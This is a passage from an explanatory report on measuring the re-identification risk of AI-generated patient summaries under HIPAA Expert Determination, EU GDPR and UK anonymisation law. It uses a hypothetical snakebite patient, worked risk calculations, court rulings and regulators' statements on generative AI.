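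The snakebite fits these criteria badly. An expert who followed the definition literally might rate its replicability as low, because a bite is not a stable trait like a birth date. But a newspaper and a medical chart can describe the same bite, and the newspaper story will still be available in ten years. For prose, a more useful test is whether two sources would describe the event in the same way.

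An attacker also needs to link the text to a source that contains names. *Assessing and Minimizing Re-identification Risk in Research Data Derived from Health Care* (Simon, Shortreed and colleagues, 2019) adds that the expert should consider how much the people in the two sources overlap. For example, if a marketing database covers half of the hospital's patients, an attacker can't use it to name the other half.

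An expert often needs population figures that no one has published, such as the number of Texas bus drivers with Fabry disease. HHS allows the expert to count within the hospital's own data and assume that a record unique there is also unique in the population. This overstates the risk, which is safer than understating it.

### Turning the judgment into a probability

The usual calculation is:

risk = probability of an attempt × probability of success if someone tries

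If the expert thinks there is a 20% chance that the software company would try to identify patients, and an attempt on a particular summary would succeed 30% of the time, the risk for that patient is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%.

The legal basis for the first factor is reasonable but open to dispute. The rule refers to what a recipient "could" do, which suggests ability more than intention. But HHS says an expert may consider agreements that limit who receives the data or forbid identification, and such agreements work mainly by making an attempt less likely. A careful expert would report the result both with and without this factor.

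The second factor depends on the attacker. Experts use three names for the main cases:

| Version of risk | What the attacker knows or wants | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor | Knows that Maria is in the release and looks for her summary | 1 ÷ the number of summaries in the release that fit her |
| Journalist | Doesn't know who is in the release and tries to put a name to any one summary | 1 ÷ the number of people in the wider population who fit it |
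| Marketer | Wants to name as many patients as possible and tolerates mistakes | the average of those probabilities over the whole release |

Suppose Maria's summary is the only one in the release that describes a bus driver with a snakebite, but four Texans fit that description. The prosecutor risk is 1 and the journalist risk is 0.25. The prosecutor risk applies to her insurer and to a colleague who knows she was in that hospital. The journalist risk better fits a stranger who finds the summary online.

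The expert must also choose between average and maximum risk. In a release of 1,000 summaries, for example, 990 might fall into 30 groups of 33 indistinguishable summaries, while the other ten are unique. An attacker who knew which patients were in the release and guessed once for each would expect one correct guess per group and ten for the unique summaries, or 40 in all, so the average risk is 0.04. The maximum risk is 1, because a unique summary can be matched to its patient with certainty. Experts commonly use the maximum for public releases, since anyone can target the patients who are easiest to identify, and an average when a contract restricts access. An expert who uses an average should still find out which patients have unique summaries.

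All these fractions assume the attacker makes only one guess. *Evaluating the risk of patient re-identification from adverse drug event reports* (El Emam, Dankar and colleagues, 2013) compares an attacker who stops after checking one possible match with an attacker who tries to check them all. If ten people fit a summary, the first attacker has a 10% chance of finding the right person, while the second will succeed if each check gives a clear answer. Checking ten candidates used to take days of phone calls and searches, but a model that can search the web makes the second attacker much more plausible.

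### Where 0.09 and the minimum group sizes come from

Most thresholds began as rules for publishing tables of counts. If a table can't show a group smaller than five, then someone guessing which member of the group is Maria has at most a one in five chance. Scaiano, Middleton and colleagues (2016), in *A unified framework for evaluating the risk of re-identification*, collected the common versions:

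| Smallest group | Highest probability | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | some data holders |
| 5 | 0.2 | a long-standing general rule |
| 11 | 0.09 | public releases in the United States |
| 20 | 0.05 | some public releases of Canadian and US patient data |

The minimum of 11 matches the Medicare and Medicaid agency's ban on publishing counts from 1 to 10, and it corresponds to a re-identification risk of 1 ÷ 11, or 0.0909. The European Medicines Agency and Health Canada set their risk threshold at 0.09 for the clinical trial reports they publish, according to *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report anonymized under EMA* (Branson, Good and colleagues, 2020). Huang and colleagues also attribute a 0.09 threshold to Ontario's privacy commissioner.

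None of these numbers has legal force under HIPAA. HHS mentions that agencies have policies on small counts but declines to set one group size for everyone. An expert who uses 0.09 can cite respectable precedents but must still explain why it suits the particular text and recipient.

A risk of 0.09 is not obviously "very small". If each of 10,000 patients faced that risk, the expected number of correct identifications would be 900. The threshold makes more sense as a ceiling for the most exposed patient, with nearly everyone else far below it. The 0.34% success rate in the NYU experiment is well under every threshold in the table, but it is an average measured against one patient list.

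Branson and colleagues tested whether people could be identified from a trial report that met the 0.09 threshold. One team anonymised the report of an eye-drop trial until the upper end of the estimated risk of re-identification was at most 0.09. A separate team then spent 145 hours trying to identify the trial's 500 American participants using social media, death records and other sources. They found six possible matches, about 24 hours of work for each, but had low confidence in all six, and nobody checked whether any was correct.

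This is fairly good evidence for the threshold, with some reservations. The trial studied cataract surgery in people with diabetes, and both the surgery and the disease are common. Four of the six possible matches came from death records, although only five people in the trial had died. Much of the risk therefore fell on the few patients with a public record of a notable event. The attack also predates models that can search the web, which could shorten those 24 hours considerably.

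### Extending the calculation to text

On a standard set of test records, the tool that Scaiano and colleagues used found 80% of the direct identifiers, but it found all of the identifiers in only 19% of the documents. They therefore count a document as a failure if the tool misses even one direct identifier, and they call this measure all-or-nothing recall.

For each type of direct identifier i, such as names or phone numbers, let wᵢ be the share of documents that contain it and rᵢ the share of those in which the tool finds every instance. The probability that a document still contains at least one direct identifier is:

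1 − ∏(1 − wᵢ(1 − rᵢ))

The symbol ∏ means multiplying the bracketed terms for all the types. If the tool inserts realistic false details, let h be the probability that a reader recognises a real one that it missed. The formula becomes:

1 − ∏(1 − h × wᵢ(1 − rᵢ))

Scaiano and colleagues set h at 0.1, based on earlier experiments with human readers. They use this value only for identifiers with an all-or-nothing recall of at least 0.9, because false details can't conceal real ones when the text is full of them. Below that recall, they set h to 1.

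Quasi-identifiers need a different formula because one of them is seldom enough. Scaiano and colleagues assume that a patient is identifiable once two have slipped through. Let n be the average number of different quasi-identifiers in a document, m the average number of times each appears, and r the tool's ordinary recall for them. The tool finds all m mentions of a detail with probability rᵐ, so the probability that a reader sees and recognises a missed one is:

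p = h × (1 − rᵐ)

The probability that this happens to at least two of the n details is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

Here the method allows h = 0.1 only if r is at least 0.7. For a restricted release, the expert multiplies both results by the probability of an attempt, which comes from checklists about the recipient's security, contracts, motives and resources. For a public release, Scaiano and colleagues leave that factor out. Finally, the expert simulates the uncertainty in all the inputs, and the upper end of the 95% range must fall below the threshold.

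In a test of this method on 120 documents from the University of Michigan, the mean risk was 0.0074 for direct identifiers and 0.0022 for quasi-identifiers. The threshold for quasi-identifiers was 0.2. The tool's plain miss rate for quasi-identifiers was 0.1243, about 56 times the calculated risk.

That reduction might be justified, but it comes from assumptions about attackers rather than from better removal of identifiers. The researchers also had a commercial interest, since several worked for Privacy Analytics, which sells de-identification software and applied for a patent on the approach (*System and Method to Reduce a Risk of Re-identification of Text De-identification*, Scaiano, Middleton and colleagues, 2017). However, the formulas are public, so anyone can try different inputs and see how the results change.

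### A worked example for 10,000 summaries

Suppose Maria's hospital wants to give a software company 10,000 summaries, one per patient. All these inputs are invented:

- Before cleaning, 30% of the summaries contain the patient's name, and the tool removes every mention in 98% of them.
- Another identifier, such as a phone number, appears in 5%, and the tool removes every mention in 96% of those.
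- Each summary has five quasi-identifiers of the kinds the tool looks for, mentioned twice on average, and the tool finds 90% of the mentions.
- The tool inserts false details, and a reader recognises a missed real one 10% of the time.
- There is a 20% chance that the company will try to identify patients.

For direct identifiers, the probability of success is 1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.30 × 0.02)(1 − 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.04), or 0.0008. Multiplying by 0.2 gives 0.00016, which is about two patients in 10,000.

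For each quasi-identifier, the probability p that it is missed and recognised is 0.1 × (1 − 0.9²), or 0.019. The probability that this happens to at least two of the five is 0.0035. Multiplying by 0.2 gives 0.0007, or about seven patients in 10,000.

The figure of seven is an average of two outcomes. Most probably, the company never tries to identify anyone and so identifies nobody. If it does try, it would be expected to identify 35 people.

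Changing one assumption at a time gives these expected numbers of identified patients:

| Change | From direct identifiers | From quasi-identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 7 |
| Public release, so an attempt is certain | 8 | 35 |
| Ten quasi-identifiers per summary instead of five | 2 | 29 |
| Placeholders instead of false details (h = 1) | 16 | 485 |
| The tool finds 70% of quasi-identifier mentions | 2 | 47 |
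| The tool finds 69% of quasi-identifier mentions | 2 | 1,682 |
| A search-enabled model recognises half of the missed details (h = 0.5) | 8 | 149 |

The jump between 70% and 69% comes from the method's cut-off. At 70%, the hospital may assume that false details hide nine out of ten misses, but at 69% it may not assume that they hide any. Scaiano and colleagues chose the 70% cut-off by subjective judgment and say that an analyst can change it. An expert whose result falls near the cut-off should show both figures.

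With placeholders, the quasi-identifier risk is 0.048, which is below 0.09, but the expected number of identified patients is 485. An expert who reported only the probability would make this release look safer than it is.

The value of h came from people reading notes, so it does not account for a model that can search for every detail in the text. Such a model could separate real details from false ones far more often than a person reading alone, because a real town and date might match a news story and false ones would not. The 0.5 is a guess, and an expert should measure it by planting known real details among false ones and asking a current model to find the real ones.

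A small sample can also make the calculation unreliable. If the expert tests 500 summaries, only about 25 will contain a phone number or similar identifier. A recall of 96% then means one miss among those 25, and the 95% confidence interval extends down to about 88%. The hospital hasn't shown that recall is at least 90%, so it shouldn't use h = 0.1 for that identifier. The answer key may also lack some identifiers, as it did in the tests by Palacios and colleagues, which makes recall look higher than it is.

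The example still leaves out the details most likely to identify Maria. The tool doesn't look for jobs, snakebites or rare diseases, so they add nothing to the result, however recognisable they make her. Scaiano and colleagues acknowledge that a single quasi-identifier may be enough in a very rare disease. Their general equation also has a term for patients whom someone can identify even though the tool worked correctly, which they set to zero for redacted or replaced text. If c is that probability and L is the risk from missed identifiers, the total is:

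c + L × (1 − c)

The same term can cover facts that the hospital left in on purpose. If a search-enabled model could identify 2% of the patients from those facts, an attempt would expose about 200 people, or 40 after multiplying by 0.2, which is more than four times the baseline total of nine. The expert has to estimate c with a linkage test like those in the earlier experiments, using the recipient's likely tools. An average of 2% would also be a poor guide to Maria's own c, which could be close to 1 if a newspaper had covered the bite.

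### Counting access controls

An expert can lower the calculated risk by limiting who can access the text and what they can do with it. A contract that forbids identifying patients reduces the chance that a company will try, but only if the company honors it. A secure environment that blocks web searches and outside files makes identification harder even for someone who breaks the contract. This is why Ford and colleagues include the probability of gaining access in their estimate.

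The determination should list these controls as conditions. In the example, raising the probability of an attempt from 20% to 100% multiplies the risk by five. If the company later copies the summaries to a system where any employee can use a search-enabled model, the recall figures may still be right, but they no longer support the conclusion.

A hospital also shouldn't count the same control twice. Limiting access to five vetted researchers could justify a lower estimate of either the probability of an attempt or the probability of access. Lowering both estimates for the same restriction would make the release look safer than it is.

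### What changes when a model writes the text

A tool based on fixed rules produces the same output each time it processes the same note, but a language model may not. It might write "in her forties" on one run and "47" on the next, so an expert's approval of the first summary doesn't cover the second.

Setting the model's randomness to zero helps, but hospitals can't always do it. Palacios and colleagues did so for seven of their eight models, but the service they used didn't accept the setting for Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall score barely changed over five runs (0.918 ± 0.001). This is reassuring about the process as a whole, but the model could still miss different identifiers on different runs.

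Releasing two versions of a summary can reveal more than either does alone. HHS warns experts who approve more than one version of a dataset to make sure that nobody can combine them. One version of Maria's summary might give her exact age and "Texas", and another "forties" and "a small West Texas town". A reader with both has her exact age and region. The hospital should save one approved version and not let staff generate replacements, because details accumulate across versions just as they do across an agent's messages.

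Model updates are harder to manage. In the tests by Palacios and colleagues, adding the hospital's own identifier types to the instructions raised Claude Opus 4.8's recall by 2.3 percentage points but lowered MiniMax M2.5's by 14.1. Instructions that are safe with one model may therefore be unsafe with its replacement. *Morpheus* (2026), on a de-identification system for Greek medical text, argues that a hospital can rely on a past validation only if it can show that the system is the same on every run. The system checks itself at start-up and computes a fingerprint of its components. A hospital that runs its own model can do something similar, but one that uses a cloud service depends on the provider to keep a fixed version available.

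The lack of columns affects every stage. Before an expert can estimate n, r or c, someone has to decide what in the text counts as a quasi-identifier. Ford and colleagues describe a useful starting point. DataLoch, a Scottish research data service, used software to search a year of discharge summaries from three Edinburgh hospitals for personal circumstances that might compromise privacy, and found that the risks differed by age group. Members of the public thought that some details, such as the ages of a patient's children, should stay only if the research needed them.

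The method by Huang and colleagues doesn't need fixed columns because it works from an attacker's ranking of possible patients. The tester runs the attack on summaries whose patients are known and finds where to cut off the ranking so that the shortened list contains the right person in, say, 90% of cases. The tester then applies the same cut-off to a new summary. If only three people remain on the list, the hospital can withhold the summary or edit it further.

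This suits generated text well, but the 90% guarantee is an average over summaries, so the method may fail more often for unusual patients such as Maria. A list of ten names can also carry more than a 10% risk, because the attacker may have good reason to prefer one of them. Huang and colleagues require the tester to recalibrate after any change to the attacker's prompt, model or copy of the web.

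### Published examples and experts' positions

The Michigan and eye-drop studies are the closest published examples of applying this approach to text, but neither involved certifying summaries written by a language model. Weatherhead and colleagues write that no published method applies Expert Determination to each prompt in a conversation with a chatbot. In their view, the framework grew out of sharing clinical trial datasets, where the expert knows in advance who will receive a fixed set of data.

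Companies offer expert determinations for text. Datavant's *Patient Privacy in the Age of Large Language Models* describes redacting notes for model training, then having an expert assess both the dataset and its intended use. That order is sensible, but Datavant is a vendor, and its description is not evidence that the resulting risk is small. The law firm Foley & Lardner warns in *HIPAA Compliance Risks with AI Scribes in Health Care* that vendors of note-writing software often call their data de-identified without strictly following either HIPAA test. A hospital should ask such a vendor for the determination itself, including the recipient and conditions it covers.

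Experts also disagree about how much to rely on numbers. Branson and colleagues favour measured risk over labels such as "low" or "medium", partly because each company assigned the labels in its own way. At the time, 61% of the submissions that the European Medicines Agency had published used such labels and 10% used a quantitative method. Branson and colleagues are right that a number is easier to check, but the example above shows how easily a guess about h or the probability of an attempt can change it. The hospital should therefore keep the inputs and the reasons for them with the result.

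### Certifying a text, a batch or a process

HHS refers to determinations about a dataset "or the method that generated such a data set", which gives some support for certifying a summarising process as well as its output. The choice depends mainly on how many summaries the hospital will release and how often:

| What the expert certifies | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each text | A few summaries, or unusual patients such as Maria | Too slow for thousands |
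| A fixed batch | A single release, such as the 10,000 summaries | Any new or regenerated text needs another check |
| A process | Summaries released every day or month | Nobody reads most of the texts before release |

For the software company, a fixed batch is the best choice. The hospital generates the summaries once, saves them, and lets the expert test those exact texts, so differences between runs and later updates to the summariser don't matter. Updates to the company's models still matter, because they change what the company can do with the summaries.

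Certifying a process takes more work. The determination should specify:

- the model version, instructions and settings;
- which parts of the record the model may read, and which details it may keep;
- the recipient and the access controls;
- how many summaries reviewers will sample, and how many failures will stop the releases;
- which changes require a new test.

Sampling gives weaker assurance than people often expect. If reviewers read 300 randomly chosen summaries and find no failures, the hospital can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. A release of 10,000 summaries could still contain almost 100 failures. To lower that limit to 0.1%, reviewers would have to read about 3,000 summaries without finding a failure.

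Das and colleagues report that an Oracle system handled 1.18 million requests to replace identifying details in one week. Security rules barred staff from reading live charts, so they monitored the system only through automated measurements. In earlier tests on private records, it replaced every name in 97% of documents, just short of the 97.5% target. At that rate, if each of the 1.16 million successful requests had involved one document containing a name, about 35,000 documents would have kept at least one real name. Some would be doctors' names, which HIPAA allows, but the hospital couldn't tell which from the automated measurements.

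A hospital that certifies a summarising process needs permission for a few reviewers to compare sample summaries with the original charts. It should repeat the linkage test, which checks whether summaries can be matched to patients using other data, when the recipient gets a stronger model or a new database, even if the summariser hasn't changed. Random sampling would probably miss a single identifiable summary among 10,000, so the software should send any summary that mentions a rare disease or a newsworthy event to a person for review before release.

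## Judging the same summary under European and UK law

An expert's certificate under HIPAA has no legal effect in Europe. Suppose Maria Lopez's hospital sends a summary that meets Safe Harbor to universities in Dublin and London. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to organisations established in the EU even if the people in their data live elsewhere, and the UK kept a very similar law after leaving the EU. Both universities must therefore determine whether the summary is personal data.

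Under both laws, information is personal data if it relates to a living person whom someone has identified or could identify. Neither law lists identifiers to remove. Under Recital 26, an explanatory passage in both laws, whether someone could identify the person depends on "all the means reasonably likely to be used", taking into account cost, time and technology.

The most detailed guide to this test is *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators. Under the draft, identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even if nobody learns their names. In the board's example, many people on a street are wearing black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one person there is doing both, so the combination identifies that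 person.

### Anonymous and pseudonymised data

Data is anonymous, and outside the GDPR, if the likelihood of identification is insignificant, even if it isn't zero. Data is pseudonymised if attributing it to a particular person requires additional information that the organisation keeps separately, such as a list matching case numbers to names. Pseudonymised data is still personal data for anyone who has that information or could reasonably get it.

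The word "de-identified" causes confusion because its legal meaning differs between the US and Europe. Ford and colleagues treat it as a legal synonym for "pseudonymised" in the UK and EU. A de-identified record in London is therefore still personal data, even though one in Texas is outside the Privacy Rule.

This is the version of Maria's record that passes the Safe Harbor list on the narrow reading:

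> A 47-year-old woman from Texas who drives a school bus and has Fabry disease came to hospital with a rattlesnake bite in 2026.

The summary could still be personal data at the university in Dublin. If a newspaper had named the bitten driver, the Texas hospital could rely on Safe Harbor as long as it didn't know about the story. The university couldn't rely on the hospital's lack of knowledge, because university staff could find the story with a quick search.

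HIPAA allows a hospital to keep a secure list linking each summary to its source record and still treat the summaries as de-identified. According to the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), an organisation still holds personal data if it keeps information that lets it identify people. A London hospital with such a list would therefore have to treat its own copy of the summaries as pseudonymised.

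The reverse can also happen. "A woman in Texas had a cold in March 2026" fails Safe Harbor because it gives the month, but it is very probably anonymous under European law.

If the summary is personal data, the university must have a legal basis for using it and qualify for one of the GDPR's exceptions for health data, such as the one for scientific research. A European hospital must also meet both requirements before it anonymises its own records, because anonymising is itself a use of personal data.

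### Singling out, linking and inferring

In a 2014 opinion, the EDPB's predecessor proposed three questions for testing whether data is anonymous. The EDPB's new draft guidelines refine these questions and will replace the opinion once final, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). An organisation can treat a text as anonymous if it passes all three, but has to investigate further before deciding if it fails any.

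Maria's paraphrase describes a school bus driver in her forties from a small West Texas town who has Fabry disease and was treated for a snakebite in early spring. Suppose it is one of 10,000 summaries in a release.

A release allows **singling out** if it contains a combination of details that belongs to only one person. Maria's almost certainly does. Most useful prose summaries would probably fail this test, because the more details a record contains, the more likely it is to be unique. A unique record doesn't necessarily reveal who the person is, but sometimes it might. The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* includes a table of six early COVID-19 admissions in South London, with only one patient in their twenties. News reports might reveal who that patient was, because so few young people were in hospital with the disease at the time. Maria's snakebite creates a similar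 risk.

The summary fails the **linking** test if someone can connect it to other information about the same person. Maria's job and the bite could match a newspaper story, and her age and treatment could match an insurance claim. The EDPB thinks data is likely to pass if nobody has recorded it elsewhere and it isn't correlated with similar information about the same person. A single blood pressure reading might therefore pass, but the bite wouldn't if the press had covered it.

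**Inferring** means using the text to learn something new about a particular person. A neighbour who recognises Maria learns that she has Fabry disease. To check whether an inference depends on a person's data, the board suggests producing the release again without that person's record. Without Maria's summary, the neighbour couldn't learn about the disease, so the paraphrase fails. The neighbour might also see that most snakebite patients in the release received antivenom and guess that Maria did too. The neighbour could make that guess just as well without her record, so it doesn't count against the release.

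The paraphrase therefore fails all three tests if we assume that any reader could have any relevant information. The EDPB calls this the simplified approach. It allows an organisation to follow this with a contextual approach, which considers who could get the text and what they could realistically do with it.

In one of the board's examples, a research institute holds patient data under strong security. It considers its own staff, public authorities, hackers and people who might receive the data by accident. It leaves out the patients' friends and families because a leak is extremely unlikely to reach them. The Dublin university might leave out the residents of Marfa for the same reason, but not if it published the paraphrase in an online journal. Either way, it would have to consider whether its own researchers could find Maria in the news.

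### The UK's motivated-intruder test

The ICO published its anonymisation guidance on 28 March 2025, according to RPC's *ICO publishes new guidance on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*. The regulator has been reviewing the guidance since Parliament changed UK data law in June 2025, but the guidance's main test is still useful. An organisation must consider whether a "motivated intruder" could identify someone from the supposedly anonymous information.

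The ICO describes the intruder as reasonably competent, with access to resources such as the internet, libraries and public records. The intruder also investigates, for example by questioning people who may know the patient or advertising for them to come forward. The ICO lists local newspaper archives, social media and AI chatbots as likely sources. If the information is especially valuable, the organisation should also consider intruders who have specialist skills or are willing to break the law.

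For Maria's paraphrase, a tester could:

1. search news and social media for a school bus driver with a snakebite in West Texas;
2. ask a chatbot with web access to do the same;
3. look for staff pages and announcements from school districts in the region;
4. call local newspapers or school offices to ask about the incident.

The paraphrase would fail if these steps led to one named woman with reasonable certainty, but it might pass if they led to two bitten bus drivers and the tester guessed between them. The ICO doesn't treat an educated guess as a disclosure of personal data, even if the guess is right.

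The risk that neighbours will recognise the patient is harder to assess. The ICO advises considering recorded information and established facts first, because it is difficult to find out what people know privately. Private knowledge still counts if there is a reasonable basis for thinking someone has it. A snakebite in a town as small as Marfa probably provides that basis, so a public release of the summary should fail even if no newspaper reported the bite.

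This test gives hospitals a better incentive than Safe Harbor does, because a hospital following the ICO's guidance has to consider what a search for Maria would find. Under Safe Harbor, a hospital that searches for her and finds her can lose its protection. A hospital should give any outside tester written permission, because re-identifying de-identified personal data without the responsible organisation's consent can be a crime under section 171 of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018.

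### EDPS v SRB and the same text in different hands

In September 2025, the EU's highest court ruled on whether the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The case involved the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the SRB asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte with codes in place of names, and kept the list matching codes to names.

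Some commenters complained that the SRB hadn't told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, ruled against the SRB, but a lower court annulled that decision. The Court of Justice set aside the lower court's judgment on 4 September 2025, according to its press release *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025).

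Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) reports that the court considered the comments to be information about the people who wrote them because they expressed personal opinions. The court also confirmed that whether coded data is personal depends on the context, including whether the holder can identify anyone. But the SRB's duty to tell people who would receive their data depended on its own position when it collected the comments. The SRB could identify the commenters, so it had this duty even if Deloitte couldn't identify them.

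The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions. Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that this regulation and the GDPR define personal data identically, so the reasoning applies to hospitals too.

A coded summary can therefore be personal data for the hospital that holds the list and anonymous for a university that has no realistic way to identify the patient. A European hospital would still have to tell patients about a planned recipient when it collects their data, even if the text will be anonymous to that recipient.

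An AI vendor that summarises charts for a hospital can't use the same argument. The EDPB says that a contractor processing data on another organisation's behalf must judge whether the data are personal from that organisation's position. If the summaries are personal data for the hospital, they are personal data for the vendor too, even if the vendor never sees the list.

The ruling on opinions may also mean that a doctor's written judgment about Maria is personal data about the doctor as well as about her. Safe Harbor lets a hospital leave doctors' names in a summary, but under the GDPR a named doctor is an identified person, so the text can't be anonymous.

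### Motives, contracts and unusual patients

Since the ruling, the EDPB has issued draft guidelines on scientific research and anonymisation. The consultation on the anonymisation draft ran until 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026), so the final version may differ. The draft would make some common arguments for Expert Determination harder to use in Europe.

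An American expert may multiply the risk of identification by the probability that the recipient will attempt it. The EDPB warns against relying on a lack of motivation, since motives are hard to prove and can change, and identification can happen by accident. An organisation may still consider whether the effort and legal risk of identifying someone would outweigh the gain.

The board also gives less weight to a contract that forbids identification. It accepts that a legal ban can make identification unlikely, unless there is evidence that people would ignore it. But it doesn't treat a contractual promise as a legal ban, and says such promises should only complement technical measures.

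The most demanding rule for a hospital with patients like Maria is that a dataset is anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for everyone in it, not just low on average. If 9,999 summaries are safe and Maria's isn't, the whole release is personal data unless the organisation handles her summary separately. Removing her summary may therefore do more to make the release anonymous than rewriting all the others.

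Whether a summary counts as anonymous can also change over time. Anonymous data becomes personal again once identification is no longer unlikely, and the EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the cost of finding and combining information. The ICO recommends a new assessment when someone publishes a relevant dataset or discovers a new attack, when the purpose changes, or before a new recipient gets access. In its example, a public authority released statistics about a programme for three years but refused in the fourth, because the programme had fewer participants and press coverage of a high-profile event had made them easier to identify.

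### The proposed change to the EU definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, information would not be personal for an organisation that couldn't identify the person, even if a later recipient could.

That last part goes further than the current rules. If the Dublin university is reasonably likely to pass Maria's summary to an insurer that could identify her, the EDPB's draft treats the summary as personal data for both organisations. Under the Commission's wording, the university could have treated it as anonymous until the insurer received it.

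The EU's data protection authorities and member states objected to the change. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* quotes the head of the EDPS as warning that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition and adds rules on pseudonymisation.

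According to an April note from the Council of the EU, the new Article 29a would move part of Recital 26 into the main text of the law and call for an EDPB opinion on when pseudonymisation is effective. The Council's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), added a paragraph on passing data to someone who can identify the people in it.

None of this is law yet. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that negotiations can't begin until Parliament adopts its own position, and that the proposal has drawn more than 1,000 amendments. On 19 November, a coalition including the French human rights group LDH was still urging lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026). A hospital should therefore apply the existing definition,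 as the court interpreted it in *EDPS v SRB*.

### Secure environments and the European Health Data Space

Researchers often don't need anonymous text if they can work with pseudonymised text in a controlled setting. This is common practice in the UK, where secure data environments follow the "Five Safes": safe people, projects, settings, data and outputs. The notes are still personal data, so the project needs a legal basis, and in England it must also respect the common-law duty of confidentiality. Ford and colleagues consider the risk in these environments very low, and say that most researchers who ask for clinical text want to turn it into structured data for statistical analysis. Researchers developing the extraction software usually need to read a sample of notes, while those using software that others have validated can run it on notes they mostly never see.

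The EU is building a similar system under the European Health Data Space, Regulation 2025/327. Most of its rules on secondary use, such as research and policymaking, apply from March 2029. Researchers and companies will apply to a national health data access body for a permit, for purposes that include health research and training medical AI. The body will provide anonymised data if that is enough for the project and pseudonymised data otherwise. Patients will be able to opt out.

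The regulation covers data from electronic health records and sets no separate anonymisation test for free text. Permit holders will work in a secure environment and may download only non-personal data. If a researcher there uses a model to summarise Maria's chart, the summary can stay inside as pseudonymised data, but it would have to be anonymous before it could be taken out. Checking thousands of prose summaries for anonymity would be much slower than checking a table of averages, which is fairly easy. A trained model needs checking too, because the EDPB warns that prompting a model can reveal information about individuals in its training data.

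Article 61(3) also forbids users to re-identify patients. Member states' comments in Table.Media's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026) list it as an example of a legal ban on re-identification. Such a ban should carry more weight than a contract in deciding which means are reasonably likely to be used, especially since violations can bring fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

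### Practical differences from HIPAA

A text can pass the American test and fail the European one, or the reverse, so a hospital with partners on both sides of the Atlantic needs to check both:

| Question | HIPAA | EU and UK law |
|---|---|---|
| What is the test? | Remove 18 kinds of identifier and have no actual knowledge that the rest could identify the patient, or show that the risk is very small | The likelihood that someone could identify the patient by means reasonably likely to be used is insignificant |
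| Who judges? | The hospital under Safe Harbor; a qualified expert under Expert Determination | The hospital and each independent recipient, subject to regulators and courts |
| How does the law treat recipients? | The Privacy Rule no longer restricts the text once it passes | The text can be anonymous for one recipient and personal data for another |
| How long does the conclusion last? | The rule sets no expiry date, though an expert may | Only while identification remains unlikely, so the organisation should review it periodically |

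## What regulators and hospitals have said about generative tools

The legal tests in the US and Europe apply to a summary whether a person or an AI system wrote it. Regulators and hospitals have published a good deal about generative AI, but most of it concerns which companies may receive a patient's data, and much less of it covers what a finished summary reveals. Maria Lopez's hospital could follow nearly all of this advice and still produce a paraphrase that identifies her.

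### What HHS has said about AI

HHS's Office for Civil Rights (OCR) enforces HIPAA. On 16 April 2026, OCR policy specialist Lisa Goldstein answered a question about AI and patient consent at a meeting of NCVHS, the committee that advises HHS on health data. She said that the HIPAA rules are technology-neutral, so they apply to all covered entities and protected health information even though they don't specifically address AI (NCVHS, *Meeting Minutes*, 2026).

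An answer at a meeting isn't binding, but this one follows from the definition of PHI, which doesn't depend on who or what wrote the text. Holland & Hart's *AI Chatbots and HIPAA* applies the same reasoning to output, counting identifiable health information as PHI whether someone enters it into a generative AI tool or the tool generates it. This is one of the few statements that deal directly with reworded text, though it comes from a law firm, and the hospital must still decide whether the text is identifiable.

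OCR's director, Paula Stannard, had spoken about AI at a HIPAA conference the week before. Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the 43rd National HIPAA Summit* (2026) reports her view that organisations should apply HIPAA's Security Rule to AI as they would to any other technology. The possible risks OCR named were data leakage, data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from) and exposing PHI to a company without a business associate agreement. "Leakage" could include a summary that reveals too much, but the speech was mainly about security and contracts.

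Members of the advisory committee were concerned that HHS had developed its policies before AI became common in medical documentation. All 11 voted for a nonbinding recommendation that HHS request information on how AI may affect patient privacy, including which protective practices have worked.

HHS had already asked for comments on AI in clinical care, but that request, *Accelerating the Adoption and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, focused on what the department could do to speed up adoption. Comments were due by 23 February 2026. The American Hospital Association (2026) urged HHS to build on existing AI policies and remove regulatory barriers. The privacy group EPIC (2026) wanted HHS to put privacy first, arguing that doing so leads to more trust and better health.

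At a public event on 25 June, officials described what they had learned. The transcript, HHS's *Accelerating the Adoption of Clinical AI* (2026), lists three needs that respondents had raised: better coordination within HHS, help with putting AI into practice, and better ways to evaluate it. The speakers didn't mention HIPAA or de-identification, but they included privacy among the principles for judging entries in a competition to develop AI tools for caregivers. EPIC's comments show that respondents did raise privacy, so the event is better evidence of the department's priorities than of what people told it.

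At the same event, HHS's research agency ARPA-H described a programme to develop AI agents for patients with heart failure. An agent would connect to the patient's health record in real time, use data from wearable devices, and be able to change medications. The programme also funds separate tools to help people supervise the agents after deployment. If an agent consults outside services, the supervision tools would need to monitor both what it discloses and whether its medical decisions are safe.

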